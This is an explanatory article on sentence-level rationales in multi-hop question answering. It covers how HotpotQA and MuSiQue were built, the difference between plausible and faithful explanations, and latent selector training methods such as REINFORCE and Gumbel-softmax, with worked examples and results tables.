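# Sentence-level rationales as explanations of multi-hop question answering, and how their quality is measured

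## What is a sentence-level rationale, and what is it meant to explain?

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system must combine facts from two or more sentences or documents to reach an answer. Each step from one fact to the next is a hop. Many systems return a short sentence-level rationale along with the answer. The rationale is a set of whole sentences from the input text that the system gives as the basis for its answer.

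Sentence-level rationales make answers faster to check. If a system draws a date from ten encyclopedia articles and gives four sentences as its rationale, a reader can check the date in a few seconds instead of searching the articles. Researchers have also wanted rationales to show how the system produced the date, which is a different purpose from letting readers check that the sentences support it.

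### A worked example

*Hop, Union, Generate* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with a question about the actress Emily Beecham: on what date did the second season of the television series she is best known for premiere? Two short documents, one about Beecham and one about the series *Into the Badlands*, contain all the information needed to find the answer, March 19, 2017. Human annotators marked four of the documents' seven sentences as supporting the correct answer, and these four sentences are called the gold rationale.

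| Sentence | Document | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beecham | Emily Beecham is an actress | Gold: identifies the "she" of sentence 2 |
| 2 | Beecham | "She" is best known for a part in *Into the Badlands* | Gold: names the series |
| 3 | Beecham | An acting award in 2011 | Not gold |
| 4 | *Into the Badlands* | The series first aired on November 15, 2015 | Gold: identifies "the show" of sentence 6 |
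| 5 | *Into the Badlands* | The plot | Not gold |
| 6 | *Into the Badlands* | The second season of "the show" began on March 19, 2017 | Gold: contains the answer |
| 7 | *Into the Badlands* | On April 25, 2017 the network ordered a third season | Not gold |

The question never names the series, so a reader has to get the name from sentence 2 before knowing whose second season to look up. *Into the Badlands* is the bridge entity, the thing that connects the two documents. Sentences 1 and 4 do humbler work, supplying the names behind "she" and "the show". (One could quibble about whether they are necessary, since the titles of the two articles would do the same job.)

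*KG-Infused RAG* (2025) includes two runs of this question that show how the second hop depends on the first. Both used Self-Ask, a prompting method in which a language model generates follow-up questions and answers them one at a time. In the first run, the model identified the series as *Into the Badlands* and then gave the correct premiere date for its second season. In the second run, which added facts from an external knowledge graph, the model identified the series as *Afterlife*, so its next question was about the second season of *Afterlife*.

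Sentences 3, 5 and 7 are distractors, meaning text that comes with the question but is not part of the gold rationale. Sentence 7 is the easiest to mistake for part of the rationale, because it has a date from the same spring and concerns a new season of the same series. Whole documents can be distractors too. Another of Zhao and colleagues' examples asks which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi, an eleventh-century earl of Northumbria, went to live. A paragraph on Copsi gives the town, York, and a paragraph on York gives the rivers, the Ouse and the Foss. The distractor is a paragraph about Two Rivers Press, a publisher in Reading, which matches the question's wording but does not help answer it. A version of the researchers' model that scored each document separately chose this paragraph.

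### Where the questions and annotations come from

The Beecham question belongs to HotpotQA, a dataset of 112,779 crowdsourced questions about Wikipedia that Yang, Qi and colleagues described in *HotpotQA* (2018). Their pilot studies showed that workers struggle to write a meaningful multi-hop question about an arbitrary set of paragraphs, so the team started from Wikipedia's hyperlinks. If the first paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second can usually serve as a bridge between them. The team sampled only links to a hand-curated set of pages, because few people can write a good question about, say, the IPv4 internet protocol. A worker then read the two opening paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that determined the answer. HotpotQA calls these sentences supporting facts, and they are its gold rationales.

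Questions of this kind are bridge questions. The dataset also has comparison questions, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" The team created these by drawing two entries from one of 42 hand-made lists of similar things. Some comparison questions take a yes or no answer, so that answering them requires both articles. For example, the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but a reader needs both articles to decide whether the two bands come from the same country.

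What a rationale has to contain depends on whether the question is a comparison or a bridge question. A comparison question names both of its subjects, so a reader can find the gold sentences, which are separate facts, in either order. A bridge question leaves one subject unnamed, so the second fact is hard to find without the first. The results of Yang and colleagues' baseline model reflect this difficulty. When the model had to search all of Wikipedia instead of ten supplied paragraphs, its F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions.

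Those ten paragraphs are the input in HotpotQA's distractor setting, which most work on rationales uses. The question writer saw two of them. The other eight come from a keyword search with the question as the query, so they tend to share its vocabulary. The team shuffled all ten.

HotpotQA's annotations are good but open to dispute. Yang and colleagues sorted 100 questions by hand and judged that 6 needed only one of the two paragraphs; later studies found many more shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also found that workers agreed less about the supporting facts than about the answers, and suggested that choosing the facts is more subjective. The gold rationale is therefore one reasonable selection, and another careful person might have dropped sentence 1.

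*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets. It joins two questions when the answer to the first is a named entity mentioned in the second. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question can be joined with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Questions can have up to four hops. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three, because the reader must find that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

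The important part is the filter, which tests whether each join really forces a reader to take the earlier step. Write $q_i$ for a sub-question and $a_i$ for its answer, and let $q_i^{m_j}$ be the same sub-question with its mention of the earlier answer $a_j$ blanked out. $C$ is the set of supplied paragraphs and $M$ is a strong trained question-answering model. The researchers want

$$M(q_i^{m_j}; C) \neq a_i \ \text{ for every join from } q_j \text{ to } q_i, \qquad M(q_i; \varnothing) \neq a_i \ \text{ for every } q_i.$$

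The model should fail without the earlier answer, and also when it is given no text. If it can still find the right successor from "Who succeeded [blank]?", the question only appears to need two hops. In practice, the team used cut-offs on answer overlap instead of requiring complete failure, and ran the test without text only on first questions. Even so, the filter removed nearly three quarters of the candidate second questions.

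Crowd workers then phrased each surviving chain as one natural question, producing 24,814 questions in all. Every question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the team chose the distractors by a search that left out the intermediate answers. Unlike HotpotQA, MuSiQue records the steps by attaching the sub-questions and their answers to each question. But it marks support by paragraph, so it has no gold sentences to compare a selection with. Both datasets are still in regular use. For example, *KGCaRe* (2026) uses HotpotQA and *ConRAG* (2026) uses MuSiQue.

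### Two meanings of one word

In this field, "rationale" first referred to reasons supplied by people. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had an annotator highlight the phrases that justified each film review's label as positive or negative. The classifier did not produce rationales of its own, but learned from the annotator's. The researchers deleted a highlighted phrase from a review and trained the classifier to be less confident about the edited copy than about the original. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

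In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to select rationales itself, without human highlights to learn from. The model picks words out of a beer review and predicts the rating from those words alone. For a beer rated five stars for appearance, a good rationale would be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They required a rationale to be short and coherent. It also had to be sufficient, meaning that the selected words could replace the full text as the input for the prediction.

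Since then, "rationale" has had two meanings that are easily confused. A gold rationale is a human judgement about what supports the correct answer. The one for the Beecham question stays the same whether a model answers November 15, 2015 or never attempts the question. A predicted rationale is a model's selection, and it accompanies that model's answer, whether right or wrong. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that brings together seven datasets with human rationales, defines rationales as "snippets that support outputs", which fits either meaning.

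Not all gold rationales began as explanations. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) points out that the sentence annotations in MultiRC, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages, were first collected to confirm that each question required several sentences. Other researchers later reused them as explanations.

Wiegreffe and Marasović also distinguish these extractive rationales from free-text explanations. An extractive rationale can only mark parts of the input, while a free-text explanation is new writing that can add what the input leaves out. One of their examples pairs a sentence about a race dog running on a track with the claim that the dog is running around its yard. An extractive explanation marks words in the pair. The free-text explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, which neither sentence states. For Beecham, free text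 could state that "the show" is the series she is known for, a connection readers must otherwise make from the four selected sentences. However, a free-text explanation need not correspond to any particular piece of the input. There are also structured explanations, such as chains of short facts. The same review reports an objection by Jacovi and Goldberg, who prefer the word "highlights" because "rationale" suggests human-like intent. The objection is reasonable, but "rationale" remains in use.

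Systems differ, finally, in how they come to select one sentence over another. Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu (2019), in *Quick and (not so) Dirty*, sort the approaches by what the selector learns from:

- Supervised selectors train on gold rationales.
- Latent selectors train only on questions and answers, and have to discover which sentences help.
- Retrieval methods rank sentences with a search formula. Yadav and colleagues' own needs no training at all: it favours sets of sentences that match the question, repeat each other little, and between them cover the key terms of the question and answer.

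The usual argument for latent selection is that gold rationales are expensive and many datasets have none. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, also argue that rationales are more trustworthy without supervision, since the model then selects a sentence only because it helps with the task. A supervised selector might include sentence 1 because annotators tend to mark sentences like it.

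### Why whole sentences

Lei and colleagues selected words, which works well for ratings because a phrase about colour can justify a score for looks. In multi-hop questions, the support lies in relations between things, so "Badlands", "second" and "March 19" explain little without the verbs that connect them. Zhao and colleagues call individual words too granular for this task, and Glockner and colleagues describe the sentence as a compromise, large enough to mean something and small enough to limit how much text each choice adds. Selecting sentences is also computationally easier because there are fewer combinations. The seven Beecham sentences allow $2^7 = 128$ possible selections, while the roughly one hundred words in them allow $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. HotpotQA's annotators also marked sentences, so a sentence selector is easy to score against their annotations.

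The compromise makes rationales less precise. Glockner and colleagues concede that even when their model answers from only one selected sentence, the selection does not indicate whether all the information in the sentence mattered. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, find the same problem in the gold annotations. One HotpotQA question asks for a singer's former band, and a supporting sentence contains two facts: that a certain album is by Malfunkshun, and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Only the second is needed. Inoue and colleagues had workers break the support for 4,588 HotpotQA questions into minimal facts, each stating a relation between two things. An automatic tool that extracted every such relation from the supporting sentences had a precision of about 11% against the workers' facts. The tool's errors surely explain some of that, but the result is consistent with gold sentences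 containing much information that the answer does not need.

Sentence 6 of the Beecham example has the same problem. It contains the network, the number of episodes, the words "second season" and the date. Suppose a system returns sentences 1, 2, 4 and 6 with the answer March 19, 2017. It may have gone from the actress to the series and from the series to the season. Or it may have found the one sentence that mentions a second season, taken the date from it, and added the other three because annotators usually mark sentences like them. The output is the same either way, so a reader can't tell from the selected sentences how the system reached its answer.

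## How does a plausible rationale differ from a faithful one?

As the Beecham example showed, sentences can support an answer that the system reached in some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties of an explanation that researchers often mixed up:

- Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.
- Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

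A sentence-level rationale can only indicate which text mattered, not describe the whole reasoning process, so it is faithful to the extent that the answer depended on the sentences in it. Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing a rationale with a gold one or by asking people for their opinion of it. DeYoung and colleagues noted when they introduced ERASER that neither method shows whether the model relied on the rationale. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses both terms for large language models.

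### One answer, four rationales

Take an invented question: in which city did the architect of the Velden Concert Hall grow up? The system receives four sentences.

- Ida Maren was the architect of the Velden Concert Hall.
- Maren grew up in Bergen.
- The critic Paul Renn, who grew up in the city of Bergen, praised the architect of the Velden Concert Hall.
- The hall seats 1,400 people.

The two Maren sentences are the gold rationale. The Renn sentence shares more words with the question than either Maren sentence and happens to contain the right city. In all four cases below, the system answers Bergen.

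| Rationale | Sentences displayed | What the answer depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and faithful | Both Maren sentences | Both Maren sentences |
| Plausible but unfaithful | Both Maren sentences | A biography of Maren in the training data |
| Faithful but implausible | The Renn sentence | The Renn sentence |
| Neither | The seating sentence | A biography of Maren in the training data |

If the system both uses and displays the Maren sentences, an ordinary reader correctly believes that Maren grew up in Bergen and that the system worked this out from the text. A developer correctly expects that if someone changed the text to say Trondheim, the answer would become Trondheim.

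If the system displays the Maren sentences but recalls the answer from training, the screen looks the same. The reader is still right about Bergen, but mistakenly believes that the system took the answer from those sentences. That mistake does no harm until the text and the training data disagree. Given the corrected text, the system would still answer Bergen. The developer, having concluded that the system reads its documents, sees no reason to test it on updated ones.

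The Renn sentence looks like a poor rationale because it offers a critic's childhood as evidence about an architect. An ordinary reader who sees it will probably reject the answer, even though the answer is correct. The sentence is still useful to a developer because it shows that the model is matching words regardless of whom the text is about. The model will answer wrongly when the critic and the architect come from different places.

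The seating sentence would also seem odd to the reader. But a developer who assumes the model relied on it will look for a link between seat numbers and cities that doesn't exist. This case and the Renn case look alike on the screen, since both show an odd sentence next to a correct answer, so a reader can't tell whether a rationale is faithful from how odd or convincing it looks.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real reasoning.

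### Why people cannot certify faithfulness by looking

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgement to test faithfulness. A person judging a rationale can only compare it with their own idea of what supports the answer, which measures plausibility. Someone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Gold rationales are also human judgements, so comparing a rationale with them measures plausibility too.

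The argument is sound, but it applies only to people inspecting a rationale. They can still run experiments, such as changing "Bergen" to "Trondheim" in the text and checking whether the answer changes.

Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would get better at judging when to trust the system, even though the highlights played no part in its decisions. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) regard the explanations that language models write for their own answers as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but still a good basis for action.

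Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a strict standard would therefore reject every method. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, down to a single input. This suits question answering, because a model might use the text for questions about obscure architects and rely on memorized facts for famous ones. It might also do both within one answer, using a memorized fact for who designed the hall and the text for where she grew up. Only one of the rationale's two sentences would then reflect how the model reached its answer.

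They do not offer a formula. They found no agreed formal definition in the literature, only tests that rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

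Tests that delete "important" text from the input assume that each part of the input contributes to the answer independently, which fits multi-hop questions badly. For example, "Maren grew up in Bergen" doesn't help unless something else identifies Maren as the architect.

### Why a bad decision should look bad

Suppose Renn grew up in Oslo, so the word-matching system answers Oslo. The faithful rationale is still the Renn sentence. It looks bad because the decision was bad, and a reader who sees it knows not to trust the answer. But it scores zero on overlap with the gold rationale. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) raised this objection to the usual HotpotQA scoring in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*. That scoring compares the selected sentences with those that support the correct answer, even when the model gave a different answer.

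Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, adjusted a simple linear classifier of images of handwritten digits so that the top left pixel contributed most to the score of every digit. The classifier's workings are fully visible in its weights, and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. On a common test of whether the most important pixel lies in the area around the digit, its explanations fell from 100% to 0%, though they were faithful before and after. The case is a little contrived, since the adjustment raised all the scores equally and so never changed which digit the classifier chose. Wang and Wang attribute the mismatch with human expectations to the model, and argue that explanations should reveal such mismatches.

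Explanations that convince people whether or not the output is correct can do harm. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) roughly estimate how much in their paper on explainable AI (XAI), *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* They imagine a diagnostic model that is right 90% of the time and explanations that persuade doctors to accept another 5% of the model's outputs. If the explanations are equally persuasive for correct and incorrect outputs, a tenth of those extra acceptances are errors, or 0.5% of all cases.

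Jin and colleagues want the field to stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanations. That would be a big change, since plausibility was the most common criterion in a review they cite, used by 62 of the 181 papers that evaluated a new explanation method quantitatively. The proposal seems too strong for sentence-level rationales. Someone who only wants to check that Maren grew up in Bergen needs sentences that support it, whether or not the system used them. But their objection to plausibility does apply to anyone who treats such sentences as a reason to trust the system's next answer.

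### What training on gold rationales changes

The obvious way to make rationales look better is to train on gold ones. Many HotpotQA systems do this with two outputs that share one representation of the text, one marking sentences and the other giving the answer. Training minimises the sum of their errors. Schuff and colleagues point out that this pushes the system towards the gold rationale even when that rationale does not support the system's answer. The marking output can learn to pick the Maren sentences while the answering output still chooses answers by matching words.

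Schuff and colleagues found signs of unfaithful rationales in two existing systems. Some answers came from sentences that the system had not marked as part of the rationale, and some marked sentences had no bearing on the answer. In the system they built on, nearly 12% of answers lay outside the marked sentences.

A system that passes only the selected text to the predictor can have a similar problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invent a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but expresses disappointment that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it treats this one as negative. But it has also learned from human rationales which words to pick, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore passes on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs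 "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would turn the prediction positive. In this example, training on human rationales has made the displayed word more plausible without changing what causes the decision.

But supervising rationales can also change how the model reaches its answer. If the rationale and the answer share a representation, learning to mark the Maren sentences may also make their content easier to use for the answer. Jin and colleagues accept this kind of training as long as the model itself learns to use the features that people consider relevant. They object when the explanation method merely presents such features.

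In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared a model trained only to answer questions with one also trained to mark supporting facts. They used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset in which the evidence is often in the first sentence of a paragraph, so a model can exploit position instead of content. They altered the paragraphs and questions and measured how much the share of exactly correct answers fell.

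| Change to the input | Fall, answers only | Fall, answers and supporting facts |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated sentence added to each paragraph | 13.4% | 11.0% |
| A harmless related sentence added to each paragraph | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Altered questions, such as asking for the younger of two people instead of the older | 48.5% | 53.0% |

Supervision helped against the unrelated sentence and hurt slightly elsewhere. Results in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) are similarly mixed, with supporting-fact supervision lowering accuracy a little in one comparison and raising it in another. *Robustifying Multi-hop QA through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (2021) describes a more targeted approach, which trains a model to judge whether a pair of paragraphs is sufficient for the answer. This reduced shortcuts that use a single paragraph. So supervision can change which evidence a model uses, though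 not reliably for the better. Overlap with gold rationales can't show whether the model's use of evidence has changed, because the overlap may rise either way.

### The story a reader takes from a rationale

Researchers have often accepted a weaker standard than dependence. According to Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper, researchers count a rationale as faithful if the predictor provably received only the selected text.

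The concert hall question shows how little this guarantees. Suppose the selector picks the two Maren sentences, and the predictor, given only those and the question, answers Bergen. Someone then edits the text to say that Maren grew up in Trondheim, but the predictor still answers Bergen because it relies on its training instead of the sentence. The selector could also have signalled the answer through its choice of sentences. Any reader would wrongly assume that the predictor took the city from one of the two sentences, since it received no others.

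Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to how people understand explanations. Social scientists distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the chain of events behind a behaviour, from social attribution, which assigns an intention to it, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People also attribute intentions to models. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for aligned faithfulness, which requires that the causal account be accurate and that the model behave as people infer from it.

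A reader might interpret the text a system selects in two ways. It could be a summary, meaning that the system condensed the input before producing an answer and then based the answer on the summary. It could also be evidence, meaning that the system produced an answer first and then selected text to support it. A select-then-predict model resembles the first case but can't guarantee it, since the selector may have determined an answer before selecting any text.

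If the predictor ignores the selected sentence, a definition based on dependence already rules the rationale out, so alignment adds little. Alignment adds more when the predictor does use the selected sentences, but the selector chose them to produce a particular answer. A reader who takes them for a neutral summary will wrongly assume that nothing important was left out.

Readers cannot tell from the sentences alone which story is right. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) argues that evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, apply a similar idea to measurement. One reader may take a rationale to mean that the answer depends on those sentences, and another that the sentences are enough to support it.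 If the text mentioned Maren's home city twice, either mention would be enough, so neither would be necessary. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete, and that evaluators have to justify the meaning they choose by how people will use the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg's own remedy commits to the evidence story by reversing the usual order. In their predict-select-verify procedure, the predictor $m$ first answers from the full text $x$. The selector then looks for a supporting selection $R$, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from the selection alone:

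$$m(R) = m(x).$$

The selector cannot steer the answer here, because the answer comes before the selection. But the predictor may still recall the answer from training. If it has memorized Bergen, it will answer Bergen whether it is given the Maren sentences, the seating sentence or a blank page, so every selection passes the check.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that the selection should be meaningful, and propose finding it by asking why the model gave one output instead of another. In one of their cases, a model had classified a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology, when the correct category was business. The model chose business when given the story without its headline, but adding just the word "Siemens" from the headline switched its answer back to science and technology, so a developer would know where to start looking for the cause of the error.

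## How can a model learn to select sentences from answer labels alone?

A latent selector is trained without gold rationales, so its only training signal is whether the predictor answers correctly from the sentences it selects.

### The sum over possible rationales

Write $x$ for the question and text together, $z$ for one possible selection of sentences, and $y$ for an answer. The model's probability of the answer is

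$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z).$$

The selector gives $p(z \mid x)$, the probability of choosing selection $z$, and the predictor gives $p(y \mid z)$, the probability of the answer given that selection. The predictor always receives the question too, which the formula omits for brevity.

Take the concert hall question again. Its four sentences allow $2^4 = 16$ selections, but suppose the selector puts all its probability on three of them. (The numbers are invented.)

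| Selection | Selector's probability | Predictor's probability of Bergen | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Maren sentences | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.295 |
| The Renn sentence | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.656 |
| The seating sentence | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.049 |

The products add up to 0.61, the model's probability of the correct answer. Training aims to raise the logarithm of this total. If the selector scores each selection and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax (the exponential of each score divided by the sum of all the exponentials), the push on each score is the last column minus the first column of numbers. This is +0.095 for the Maren pair, +0.156 for the Renn sentence and −0.251 for the seating sentence.

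Training pushes the seating sentence down, as it should, but it pushes the critic sentence up the most. Because the label covers only the answer, training can't separate a sentence that supports the answer from one that leads to it by luck. The selector can learn to avoid word matching only from questions where word matching gives the wrong answer, so if these are rare in the training data, it will keep relying on word matching. Every method below runs this risk.

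Computing the sum also takes many runs of the predictor, because each selection needs its own run and the number of selections doubles with every added sentence. In MultiRC, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages, a 15-sentence passage has 32,768 possible selections. If every passage were that long, one pass through the 24,029 training examples in ERASER's version would take nearly 800 million runs instead of 24,029. A film review can reasonably have 36 sentences, which gives about 69 billion selections.

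If the selector picks one set of sentences and the model trains on that set, the selector stops learning. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Suppose the selector includes any sentence that scores above 0.5. Moving a score from 0.62 to 0.63 leaves the selection the same, so the error stays the same and the selector's gradient is zero, although the predictor still gets a useful gradient.

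One could instead weight each sentence by its score, for example 0.62 for one sentence and 0.38 for another. Gradients then flow through the scores, but the predictor receives every sentence, so the sentences shown as the rationale are no longer the sole basis of the answer.

### Trying selections at random

Lei and colleagues avoided both obstacles by sampling. Their selector gives each word of a beer review a probability, draws a selection at random from those probabilities, and passes it to the predictor. The cost of a selection $z$ is

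$$\text{cost}(z) = \lVert \hat{y}(z) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

where $\hat{y}(z)$ is the rating predicted from the selection, and $z_t$ is 1 if word $t$ is in the selection and 0 if not. The $\lambda_1$ term charges for every selected word. The $\lambda_2$ term charges for every switch between selected and unselected text, which favours phrases over scattered words.

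These penalties are large compared with the prediction error. In the main experiments, $\lambda_1$ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and $\lambda_2$ was twice as large. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, one six-word phrase in the middle of a review has two switches and a penalty of 0.003, while six isolated words have twelve switches and a penalty of 0.009. The difference is 0.006. The same kind of predictor had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on full reviews, with ratings scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

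Training minimises the average cost over the selector's own random draws. The gradient for the selector's parameters $\theta$ comes from a standard identity, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z \text{cost}(z)\, p_\theta(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\big[\text{cost}(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The estimate uses only the value of the loss, so there is no need to differentiate through the hard choice of sentences. Training shifts probability from selections with high loss to those with low loss. This gradient estimator, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning.

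The average error differs from the sum in the previous section. The error for an answer is usually the negative logarithm of its probability. In the concert hall table, the error of the total is $-\ln 0.61 = 0.49$, but the average of the three separate errors is 0.82, of which the seating sentence alone contributes 0.69. Averaging errors therefore penalizes a useless selection even when other selections would have made up for it. That seems right for a system that will eventually show its reader one selection.

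Sampling adds noise to training. Suppose a draw contains both Maren sentences and the seating sentence. If the predictor answers correctly, the loss is low, and the update wrongly credits the seating sentence along with the other two. Only many further draws can correct this. Lei and colleagues suggested variance reduction techniques to make training more stable.

The method worked well on beer reviews. About a thousand reviews had labels showing which aspect of the beer each sentence described, so the team could check whether the selected words came from sentences about the right aspect. The share that did was 96% for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A baseline that picked the words with the highest attention weights (a network's internal weighting of its input) scored 81%, 88% and 65%. The test is fairly lenient, since any word from a sentence about the right aspect counts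 as correct.

Ratings for different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%, so praise for the smell also predicts a good score for looks. Such labels therefore do little to train a selector to favor words about looks over words about smell, which is another form of the Renn problem. The researchers solved it by hand, keeping only reviews whose ratings diverged, about 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect out of 1.5 million. They left out taste because it was still too closely tied to the overall rating.

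The method did not work on longer reasoning tasks. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues rebuilt it with newer components and tested it on MultiRC and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a Wikipedia article either supports or refutes a claim. Trained without gold rationales, the model had zero overlap with them on both datasets. Its answer scores did not reveal this failure, because they were 71.8 on FEVER and 64.8 on MultiRC, almost the same as when it was trained with gold rationales (71.9 and 65.5).

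### A target for how much to select

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, kept random selection but replaced REINFORCE, which they found unstable. Their selector reads the whole text, gives each sentence $j$ a probability $p_j$, and includes the sentence with that probability, independently of the others. It never masks the question.

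To get gradients through the coin toss, they used the Gumbel-softmax trick. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) had already applied it to Lei and colleagues' model for faster and more stable training. The trick separates the randomness from the parameters. In its standard form for a yes-or-no choice, the computer draws two random numbers $g$ and $g'$ from a fixed distribution and calculates

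$$m_j = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} + g - g'}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (Paranjape and colleagues print a shorter version with one random number.) The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 0.7, controls how close the results come to 0 or 1.

Suppose $p_j = 0.8$, so the log term is 1.39. If $g - g'$ is −0.5, the sentence gets a mask value of 0.78 and mostly stays in. If $g - g'$ is −2, the value is 0.29 and the sentence is mostly out. The value is above one half exactly 80% of the time. For any fixed draw, a slightly higher $p_j$ gives a slightly higher mask value, so the selector receives a gradient. However, a sentence that is mostly out is still partly included. The fractions are an approximation used in training, and at test time the model either keeps or drops each sentence entirely.

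The loss adds a penalty to the answer error:

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[-\log p(y \mid m \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p_j \,\|\, \pi\big).$$

Here $m \odot x$ is the text after masking, and $\pi$ is the share of sentences that the researchers expect a rationale to contain. The KL divergence measures how far the selector's probability for a sentence departs from that expectation:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \pi) = p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1-p_j)\ln\frac{1-p_j}{1-\pi}.$$

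With the value used on FEVER, $\pi = 0.2$, a sentence with a selection probability of 0.9 has a penalty of $0.9 \ln 4.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.125 = 1.354 - 0.208 = 1.15$.

| Probability of selecting the sentence | Penalty when π = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 |

Excluding a sentence with near certainty also carries a small penalty. The penalty is lowest when the selector gives every sentence a probability of 0.2, regardless of its content, and only the answer error moves the selector away from that.

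The loss favors useful sentences only weakly. Suppose a single sentence settles a FEVER claim, and without it the predictor can only guess between "supported" and "refuted", an error of $\ln 2 = 0.69$. With $\beta = 1$, the value the researchers used, the loss is lowest when the selector picks that sentence with a probability of just one third. A useful sentence gets a higher probability than the others, but not by much, so at test time the model uses the ranking alone and keeps the top 20% of sentences.

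A simple penalty per selected sentence, as in Lei and colleagues' work, sets no target for the share of sentences to select. Paranjape and colleagues tested a length penalty that applied only above a target, but the selector still chose too few sentences. On MultiRC, it chose 11% of sentences when the target was 25%, while the KL version chose 26%.

The results below show the answer score and token F1, which measures word overlap with the gold rationale. Both are out of 100. For the full-text model, token F1 is calculated using the entire text as the rationale.

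| Model | FEVER answer | FEVER overlap | MultiRC answer | MultiRC overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 89.5 | 33.7 | 66.8 | 29.1 |
| Plain length penalty | 83.1 | 40.9 | 59.7 | 19.9 |
| KL penalty | 84.7 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 24.9 |
| 25% of examples with gold rationales | 88.8 | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.0 |

The KL penalty beats the plain one throughout, though only by a point or two on FEVER. With either penalty, answer quality is about five points or more lower than with the full text. On MultiRC, the learned selection matched the gold rationale less well than the full text did. The full text has perfect recall, which raises its score, but a selector that had found most of the evidence should still have scored much higher.

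The researchers then added gold rationales for a quarter of the training examples and replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards high probabilities on gold sentences. Answer scores came within a point of the full-text model's on both datasets, and overlap on MultiRC more than doubled. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, the answer score fell from 65.2 to 63.4.

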